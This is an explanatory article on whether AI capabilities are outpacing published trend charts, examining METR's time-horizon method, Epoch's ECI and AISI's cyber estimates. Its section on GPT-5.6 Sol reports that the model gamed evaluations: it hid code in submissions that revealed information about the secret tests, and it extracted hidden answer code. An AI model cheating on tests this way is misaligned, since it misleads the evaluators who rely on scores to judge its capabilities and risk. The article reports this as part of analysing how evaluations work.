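# Whether AI capabilities are rising faster than published trend charts show

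## What a capability trend chart measures

Researchers track AI progress with trend charts, which plot the test scores of successive models against their release dates and run a line through the best scores. Forecasters extend the line to estimate what later models will be able to do. Much of the public discussion draws on charts from three organisations: METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley; Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI); and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests how well models can hack.

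In 2026 several models scored above the trend lines on their charts. AISI described one case in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In February it had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could handle was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight. It then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both "substantially exceeded" the revised trend. AISI could not say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

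The surprises continued in November, when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the ECI, more than the earlier trend would have predicted. In December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

### From tasks to a frontier

Making a trend chart starts with choosing tasks. METR uses mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can grade. AISI's tasks ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, which takes two skills. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness in software, such as a line of code that could let an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development is turning a known weakness into a working means of unauthorised access or control,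 for example by working out the exact input that makes the program run an attacker's commands. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that an attacker needs both. A model can improve at one much faster than the other, and a chart labelled "cyber" may not show which skill improved faster.

Next the testers run each model on the tasks, usually several times, because the same model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. The results depend heavily on settings such as the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting a task (a token is a short piece of text). This budget is a rough measure of the computation spent. AISI keeps it low so that old and new models face the same conditions, and accepts that the results understate what current models can do. The results also depend on which checkpoint is tested. A checkpoint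 is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. AISI got stronger results from a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview than from the one it tested first, so estimates of what the best models can do may shift without a new release.

The simplest score is the percentage of tasks solved, but it no longer distinguishes between models once they all score close to the attainable maximum. A benchmark (a standard test) in this state is called saturated. The attainable maximum can be well below 100%, because correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key has errors.

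Chart-makers therefore convert raw results into measures with no upper limit. One is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. GPT-4's 50% time horizon is about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), so GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a professional four minutes. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model spends on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

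The other common measure comes from item response theory, a statistical method that uses right and wrong answers to estimate test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty jointly. It can place models evaluated on different tests on one scale, provided the tests overlap enough. The ECI is a scale of this kind that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

The frontier is the best score reached by any model up to a given date, so it can never fall. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the usual rule, under which a release counts only if it beats every earlier one. This excludes most models, including a strong model that comes out a week after a slightly stronger one.

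A trend chart also depends on whose models it includes and how it dates them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview should be compared with earlier Claude models and that it breaks their trend. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that this kind of comparison means much. *How good is Mythos?* (2026), an analysis of public test results, dates most models from the day they became generally available, but dates Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic published its results, when only selected partners could use it. This makes Mythos Preview look early, and the analysis warns that the difference in dating may account for part of its lead.

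### From a frontier to a forecast

Suppose the longest time horizon is one hour in January and doubles every four months. It is then two hours in May, four in September, eight the next January and 16 the next May. On an ordinary axis the points bend upward more and more sharply. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, they lie on a straight line. If h₀ is the starting horizon and D the doubling time (the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles), the horizon after t months is

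h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D), so log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/D,

which is a straight line with slope 1/D. This affects what "acceleration" means. An upward sweep on an ordinary axis may be nothing more than steady exponential growth, and progress in time horizons has accelerated, in the sense used here, only if the line on the logarithmic chart bends upward. The ECI needs no logarithm, because its frontier has moved in roughly straight lines as it stands. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

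Equal steps along a straight trend line may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR estimates each model's time horizon without using its release date. Release dates enter only when the analyst fits the trend line, so the exponential growth on METR's chart is a finding, not an assumption of the method. The analyst chooses where the line starts, and that choice can change the doubling time by a factor of two. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, gives a doubling time of about seven months for the whole record and about 3.5 months from 2024 onward.

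Extending the line past the last point gives the predicted score for a later date. AISI says its curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and Epoch AI calls extrapolating its own index a "naive forecast".

### Months ahead of trend

A surprise of five ECI points and a surprise of eight hours on a time-horizon chart are hard to compare until both become lengths of time. A model's months ahead of trend are how much later the fitted line would have reached the score the model has now. On an index that rises in a straight line,

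months ahead = 12 × (observed − predicted) / points per year.

At 14 points a year, a model seven points above the line is six months ahead. On a chart of doublings,

months ahead = log₂(observed / predicted) × doubling time.

If the horizon on the trend line is eight hours and the model reaches 16, the model is one doubling above the line. With a doubling time of four months, it is four months ahead of the trend.

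How far ahead of the trend a model appears depends on the slope of the trend line as much as on the model. A horizon of 16 hours against a predicted eight is four months ahead on a line that doubles every four months, but seven months ahead on one that doubles every seven. An analyst who has already accepted a faster trend will therefore find every new model less surprising. Measurement error also affects the estimate. If the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 24 hours, the four-month lead could be anywhere from about two to about six months, even before accounting for uncertainty in the line itself.

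### Three meanings of "steeper than the chart"

People who say AI is advancing faster than the charts show may mean any of three things. The first is a level jump, a one-time rise above the trend line after which progress continues at the old rate. The second is a slope change, a lasting change in the rate itself. The third is benchmark lag, where a benchmark, or the chart built on it, understates what models can do in real use. In that case, actual progress may have been smooth throughout.

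A level jump and a slope change look identical on the day the surprising model comes out and differ only in the models that follow. The table continues the example above, in which the line doubles every four months and a model reaches 16 hours where the line predicted eight. For the slope change, the table uses a doubling time of two months from then on.

| Best time horizon | Old line | Level jump | Slope change |
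|---|---|---|---|
| At the surprise | 8 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Four months later | 16 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours |
| Eight months later | 32 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours |

After a level jump, the lead over the old trend line stays at four months permanently, while after a slope change it grows to eight months and then to twelve. It is also possible that the old line still holds and the model was just early or its score lucky. In that case, no model sets a new record in the next four months, and the line catches up.

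One more model will often not be enough to tell a jump in level from a change in slope. After four months, the two predictions differ by a factor of two, which is about the width of the measurement error in the example above. The models that could settle the question are also likely to be too capable for METR's or AISI's tasks to measure well. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours.

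If the benchmark lags behind capabilities, the next model will score close to its predecessor on the old test because there is little room left to improve, and the chart may even seem to flatten. The gap between the two models should be wider on a harder test or with a larger token budget. If older models retested under these new conditions also do much better than the chart had indicated, then some of the apparent leap happened earlier, unnoticed.

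A test that understates every model's capabilities by the same proportion puts the whole trend line too low but leaves its slope correct. If the test understates newer models more, the slope is too shallow. There is some reason to suspect this second error, because AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from token budgets larger than the one used for its chart.

The three can also occur together. Epoch AI's best description of the arrival of reasoning models is a one-off jump combined with progress two to three times as fast as before.

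### Where forecasters disagree

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on three of the four measures it examined has sped up since 2023, rather than following a single straight line. It dates the speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A model released in 2026 can fall exactly on the faster line that began then, so it can be on trend even though progress has accelerated.

*How good is Mythos?* argues that recent models are roughly on trend. It puts Mythos Preview one to two months ahead of trend in general ability and less than one month ahead on a pooled set of cyber tests. A month later, Epoch AI put the same model about seven months ahead on its own cyber index, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI had results from a later checkpoint and from harder tests released in the meantime, so the two estimates conflict less than they appear to.

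In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted METR's data with an S-shaped curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and later levels off. They argued that the data alone could not rule out either this curve or an exponential, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too. METR objects that when such curves are fitted to only the early part of the S, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

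A new model soon exceeded the limit implied by the particular S-curve that Ge and colleagues drew. Their curve had its midpoint in June 2025, and a curve of that shape levels off at twice its midpoint height. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly be much above four and a half hours. Their preprint is dated February 4, 2026, and on February 20 METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon of around 12 hours.

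Their broader argument still holds even though the fit failed. They suggest that a series of separate advances, each of which eventually levels off, can look like one continuous exponential as long as new advances keep arriving. In that case, the trend continues only if there is another advance on the scale of reasoning models. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether there will be one, because a fit to past scores cannot show that.

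## METR's time-horizon chart and the limits of its task set

METR's chart dates from March 2025, when Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Benchmark scores were rising quickly, but it was unclear what they meant for real work, so the paper proposed expressing them as the working time of a skilled person. METR's post of the same title (2025) reports that the time a skilled person needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, and that models at the time passed almost all of the shortest tasks. METR attributes this to agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line) usually having the skills for each step but failing to string many steps together.

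### Timing people, running agents, fitting a curve

To measure how long tasks take, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A typical task gets about four attempts. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one slow worker from dominating the result. For example, successful times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR adopted in January 2026 had no valid timings and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

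METR thinks these lengths probably exceed what an expert would need at work, because the hired professionals start each task without prior context, like a new employee or a freelancer. But the lengths could also be too short, because the mean excludes people who gave up, who would presumably have needed the longest. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

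Next, METR connects a model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it, and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. The model then attempts each test task in six separate runs, within limits on tokens and time, and a program scores the results. Afterwards, reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and runs have to start again.

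For each model METR now has a list of tasks, each with a human time and a record of passes and failures. It fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. At p = 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is the task length t at which log₂ t = α/β. At p = 80% the odds are four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is the task length at which log₂ t = (α − 1.39)/β.

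A hypothetical model with α = 4.9 and β = 0.7, with time measured in minutes, has a 50% horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 32 minutes. The ratio between the two depends only on β, so if β stays the same from model to model, both horizons double at the same pace. METR finds that the two trends are very similar. It does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

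At its 50% horizon, a model passes about half of its attempts overall, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the range around its horizon at the time. GPT-5 passed about a third of them on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. A different mixture of tasks would therefore give a different horizon.

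The last step is to fit an exponential trend line to the frontier models. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a specific date. The exponential fit the models released up to March 2025 much better than either.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis suggests one easy improvement to METR's headline method, which is to use a single slope, β, for all models instead of a separate one for each. This version, which METR had itself tried, predicted held-out results better on all but one of twelve measures. It should help most with the newest models, which have too few failures to determine their own slopes. However, it assumes that success falls off with task length at the same rate for a 2026 model as for GPT-4.

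### How seven months became three and a half

In the original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could cheat too easily. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The table gives the doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR reports them.

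| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure at the top right combines new estimates with old ones for the models before 2023, because METR did not retest those.

In both columns, progress gets faster as the starting date gets later. Because this happens with both sets of tasks, it is decent evidence of a real slope change. The doubling time since 2023 also drops by a fifth from one column to the other, but that drop is very weak evidence about AI, because the two columns cover mostly the same models and differ chiefly in their tasks.

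For example, the time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 on the new tasks, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320. The gap between them grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5, which shortens the doubling time over those 32 months from 5.6 months to 4.9. Four-fifths of the change comes from GPT-4's lower estimate, and GPT-4 was nearly three years old by then.

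METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which is natural when tasks are added without a rigid selection rule. It also moved its tests to Inspect, a framework built by AISI, and found that this explained only a small part of the shift.

GPT-4's score is also uncertain for a reason unrelated to the update. Both the old and new estimates fall between two and 30 minutes, the easy range that Nguyen and Fithian identified, where a slight change in pass rate is enough to move the horizon by several minutes. GPT-4 also anchors the lower end of the line that starts in 2023. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

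Another weak point is that METR treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler tested this by carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

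Both results make sense if the error is the same for every task, because it then shifts the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, and ErnestScribbler identifies a possible one that the public data can neither confirm nor rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, they would have finished faster than a typical professional, and the recorded task lengths would be too short. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

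METR replaced the chart again on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. It also adds more open-ended tasks, including some judgment tasks that models still do poorly on. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

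That is a doubling time of 110 days, or a tenfold increase per year. It is faster than the 131 days since 2023 but slower than the 89 days since 2024, so it does not point to a further acceleration during 2026. The trend already visible in January seems to have continued.

### Where each slope pointed for November 2026

The choice between these doubling times matters a great deal after only one year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, or five hours and 20 minutes, in November 2025. With a doubling time of D days, the horizon a year later is

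5.33 hours × 2^(365/D).

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 17 hours |
| 131 days | 2.8 | 37 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 92 hours |

METR rounds its doubling time of 196 days up to "seven months"; the unrounded figure gives 19 hours. Someone extrapolating from the whole record in late 2025 would have expected models to handle about two days of human work by now, or more than two working weeks if they used only the record since 2024.

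METR's new figure falls between them. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon has grown 7.5-fold since Opus 4.5, or 2.9 doublings. Over twelve months, that is one doubling every 126 days, close to the 131-day line. But GPT-6 Astra came out somewhat before the report, and each month of that gap shortens the doubling time by about ten days.

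The match is less impressive than it looks because the two ends of the comparison come from different sets of tasks, and January's update showed that new tasks alone can move a model's score by half. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from just under three hours to just over twelve. With a 131-day doubling time, that range becomes 20 to 84 hours after a year. A time horizon of a work week is hard to reconcile with a seven-month doubling time unless Opus 4.5 was much better than its score, but it does little to distinguish a doubling time of 131 days from one of 110.

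### Why near-perfect scores leave the horizon undetermined

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the difficulty of measuring time horizons at the top of the old chart. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks longer than that, and only a few of those reach 16 hours. People completed timed runs on just five of the 31, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

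This is a problem because the 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and only tasks near that length help much in locating it. According to one outside breakdown, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. Those results show that its horizon is well above an hour, but whether the estimate is ten hours or fifty depends almost entirely on the longest tasks.

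Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose a model passes 95% of one-hour tasks, and suppose its pass rate on eight-hour tasks is known only roughly. The logistic curve through the two points gives these horizons:

| Pass rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 65% | 14 hours |
| 75% | 28 hours |
| 85% | 158 hours |

In a group of 31 tasks, ten percentage points is about three tasks. Passing three more would raise this model's time horizon from 14 hours to 28, and passing another three would raise it to nearly a month of full-time work. By then the fitted curve is so shallow that it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. This also makes the confidence intervals lopsided, since a few extra passes raise the horizon far more than a few extra failures lower it.

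If a model passed every task, the data would set no upper limit on its time horizon. Any curve that stays near 100% until after the longest task would fit, and moving the curve further out would always improve the fit slightly. Statisticians keep the estimate finite with regularization, a penalty on extreme parameter values. The penalty matters most when the data are thinnest, and the published horizon then partly reflects how strong a penalty the analyst chose.

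METR ran into this territory in February 2026. It first put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and later revised that to the figure of around 12 hours now on the chart. In between, on March 3, it corrected a regularization mistake that had affected its measurements. METR's log does not name the models involved, but a mistake of that kind would be expected to show up most at the top of the chart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the revised 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and blames its width on a benchmark that is nearly saturated. (Cotra works at METR, and the model had already made a forecast from January look too low.)

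When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview can do long software tasks, but "at least" means its horizon could be 30 hours rather than 16.

Adding tasks does narrow the intervals. METR doubled the number of long tasks in January, which cut the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, and the upper end of its interval was 5.5 times its estimate.

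### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

By June 2026, how METR handled a few runs could affect the result more than the model's capability did. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR uses "cheating" to mean passing a task by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests used to score it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

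The analyst has to decide what to do with those runs, and METR reported all three options.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the model is level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview by the first figure, and that the last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

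Each rule depends on an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a success assumes the model would have succeeded anyway, while counting it as a failure assumes it would have failed, which is too harsh on a model that took a shortcut through a problem it could have solved. Leaving the runs out is neutral only if models cheat equally often on easy and hard tasks. In this case, it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the curve fitted without them has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of work.

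The gap between 11 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or some 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. A trend line drawn from Opus 4.5 at that rate would have reached about 16 hours by June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore two months behind the trend under the rule that gives 11 hours, and 17 months ahead under the rule that gives 270.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. This is a sensible way to assess one model's risk, but because the conclusion partly relies on the trend, it is not new evidence that the trend held. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

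METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. With a clearer prohibition, the same model might have cheated less and received a different time horizon.

### The call for a bigger benchmark

In April 2026, before METR had published a result for Mythos Preview, two critics argued that METR needed a bigger benchmark. They objected that the intervals were too wide to separate models that any programmer could tell apart, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also objected that the graph cut off the top of Opus 4.6's interval, which hid how far ahead of the trend the model might be. They said METR had money and should spend it on tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days. They also claimed that METR understated the abilities of the best systems by not testing models inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic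 and OpenAI sell.

The last claim was wrong. METR had tested both tools and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds, and the critics corrected their text.

METR staff accepted much of the rest of the criticism. One of them agreed that the horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the suite could measure accurately. They also made a fair technical point about the confidence intervals. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models together. If the suite is too easy, for example, the horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both too high. The intervals can therefore overlap even when the data show clearly that one model is better. This argument supports the ranking of models more than the estimates of their horizons in hours. It is also weaker for the most capable models, because the few tasks that a new model fails may be ones that no older model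 came near completing.

They also said that money is not the only obstacle. METR's existing human timings had taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete. The difficulty grows with task length, because fewer people can do the longest tasks and because real projects of more than 16 hours are seldom self-contained. METR and Epoch AI had together built one set of very long tasks, MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate an existing program. It was less representative than the existing suite, and models had partly saturated it before it was finished. Epoch AI reported that Opus 4.6, which had a nominal horizon of 12 hours, had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task that would probably take an engineer weeks.

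That result is technically consistent with a 12-hour horizon. A model with that horizon should pass some much longer tasks, and rebuilding a program whose behaviour can be checked at every step suits AI unusually well. But the result shows why the top of the chart shouldn't be read as a limit on what models can do.

The METR staff also suspected that the original time horizon might not be worth keeping much longer. They mentioned alternatives such as having AI judges estimate how long a task would take, or measuring how much faster researchers work with AI, but many of these would not produce results in human hours. The November update still measures in human hours and raises the upper limit of what the chart can measure, but Faisal reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates. On the old suite, that was true only of the longest tasks. If experts misjudge week-long tasks by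 a different factor from hour-long ones, the error will distort the slope, which until now has been the most reliable part of the chart.

### Checking a surprise against the chart

A reader can compare the low end of a high score's interval with the trend line before treating the score as a break in the trend. The table makes this comparison for three 2026 models, using a line that starts at Opus 4.5 and doubles every 131 days. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures use METR's usual rule for cheating. Minus signs mark values behind the line.

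| Model | Line | METR's estimate | Months ahead of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 8 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) | 2.5 (−2.5 to 13) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 11 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) | 2.5 (−1.4 to 10) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | 16 hours | 11.3 hours (5–40) | −2.3 (−7.4 to 5.5) |

None of the three models passes, because all three intervals include the line, even before allowing for the uncertainty about Opus 4.5 itself. A slope change would produce a growing lead, which the central figures do not show. With the 89-day doubling time METR had already published when these models came out, Opus 4.6 is only a month ahead of the line and Mythos Preview about ten days.

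At the upper ends of its estimates, METR's data are also compatible with Mythos Preview being ten months ahead of trend, so anyone who cites the chart as proof that the model was on trend is also claiming too much. To find out which is true, METR would have to run Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on one set of tasks long enough that each model genuinely fails a good share of them. Until a model fails many tasks longer than its stated horizon, that horizon is best read as a minimum.

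## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the choice of curve

METR's chart depends on one set of tasks, so it loses precision whenever those tasks become too easy for models. The ECI draws on benchmarks from many groups, and Epoch AI can add harder ones as they come out. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, but a model needs results on only four to be included.

### Joining tests that no single model has taken

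The index gives each benchmark its own S-shaped curve. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is

score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, which becomes its ECI. The benchmark's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model would score 50%, and its discrimination, a, is how steeply scores rise with ability around that point. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

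On a benchmark with b = 150 and a = 0.2, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 12%, a model at 150 should score 50%, and a model at 160 should score 88%. After that the curve flattens. Going from 170 to 180 adds less than two percentage points, a difference that noise can easily hide.

Now suppose a harder benchmark comes out, and the model at 160 scores 12% on it. If the new benchmark is equally steep, a score of 12% puts the model ten points below the benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty must be 170. A later model that scores 88% on the new benchmark must be at 180, even if nobody ran it on the old one. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks at once, finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce the actual scores.

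According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, one benchmark is useful for one to three years. The index outlasts any single benchmark because its benchmarks overlap. Epoch AI keeps saturated tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics) in the index because they still distinguish between the weaker models of earlier years.

This only postpones saturation, because someone has to keep writing harder tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates saturation using a simplified model of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems. In this model, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The margin grows because the slope of the curve at a score p is a × p(1 − p), about five times smaller at 95% than at 50%. The same error in the score therefore produces an error about five times larger in the estimated ability.

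OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, which would make the margin about ten points. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% as recently as early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

As on METR's chart, a perfect score sets no upper limit on a model's ability, so the analyst has to cap the score. On a benchmark with a = 0.2, a cap of 99% puts the model's ability 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a cap of 99.9% puts it 35 points above. The model's scores on other benchmarks limit this effect, but Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cap still affects the index.

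### Why old scores move

θ and b enter the formula only as a difference. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty therefore leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every a. Because the benchmark results fix neither a zero nor a unit, Epoch AI has to choose both. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff said they had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and planned to keep roughly those values as they added benchmarks. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and 14 points a year is 70% of that gap each year.

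Every other score can move when Epoch AI adds a benchmark or a new result, because a change in one benchmark's estimated difficulty affects all the models that took it. The table compares scores from an analysis of data up to December 2025 with those from September 2026. (The earlier analysis also included some older models, which may account for a little of the difference.)

| Model | Earlier score | September 2026 score |
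|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in the first column and trails it slightly in the second. Re-estimating the scores affects the newest models most, because they lie beyond both anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If new results shrink the estimated gap between the anchors by 5%, each point becomes 5% smaller, and a model at 160 rises to 161.6 without being retested. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 entered the index at 161 in June 2026. By September, its score was 162.5.

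Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula guarantees only that, on a given benchmark, the same gain in points multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, wherever the model starts. On a benchmark with a = 0.2, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds by 7.4. Another S-shaped function would space the models somewhat differently. The overall upward trend would probably remain, but a small bend in the line might disappear.

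The single number also averages over different skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject and gives Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points below Astra overall but three points above it in software engineering.

### Eight curves through the same points

In its April 2026 study of whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures. Two were the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with the same item response formula. One was a mathematics index, fitted question by question to several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and practice problems for a school competition. The other came from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual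 problems.

Epoch AI adjusted the WeirdML scores because a model can get some answers right by guessing and some questions have a ceiling below 100%. It subtracted the guessing rate from each score and divided the result by the difference between the ceiling and the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 10% and a ceiling of 90%, a raw score of 20% becomes 12.5%, while 50% stays the same.

The candidate curves range from steady progress to a singularity. In the table, y is the measure, t is time in years, and a and b are constants unrelated to the benchmark parameters above.

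| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump and change slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | Can change once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
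| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because the METR measure is already a logarithm, the exponential curve there means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

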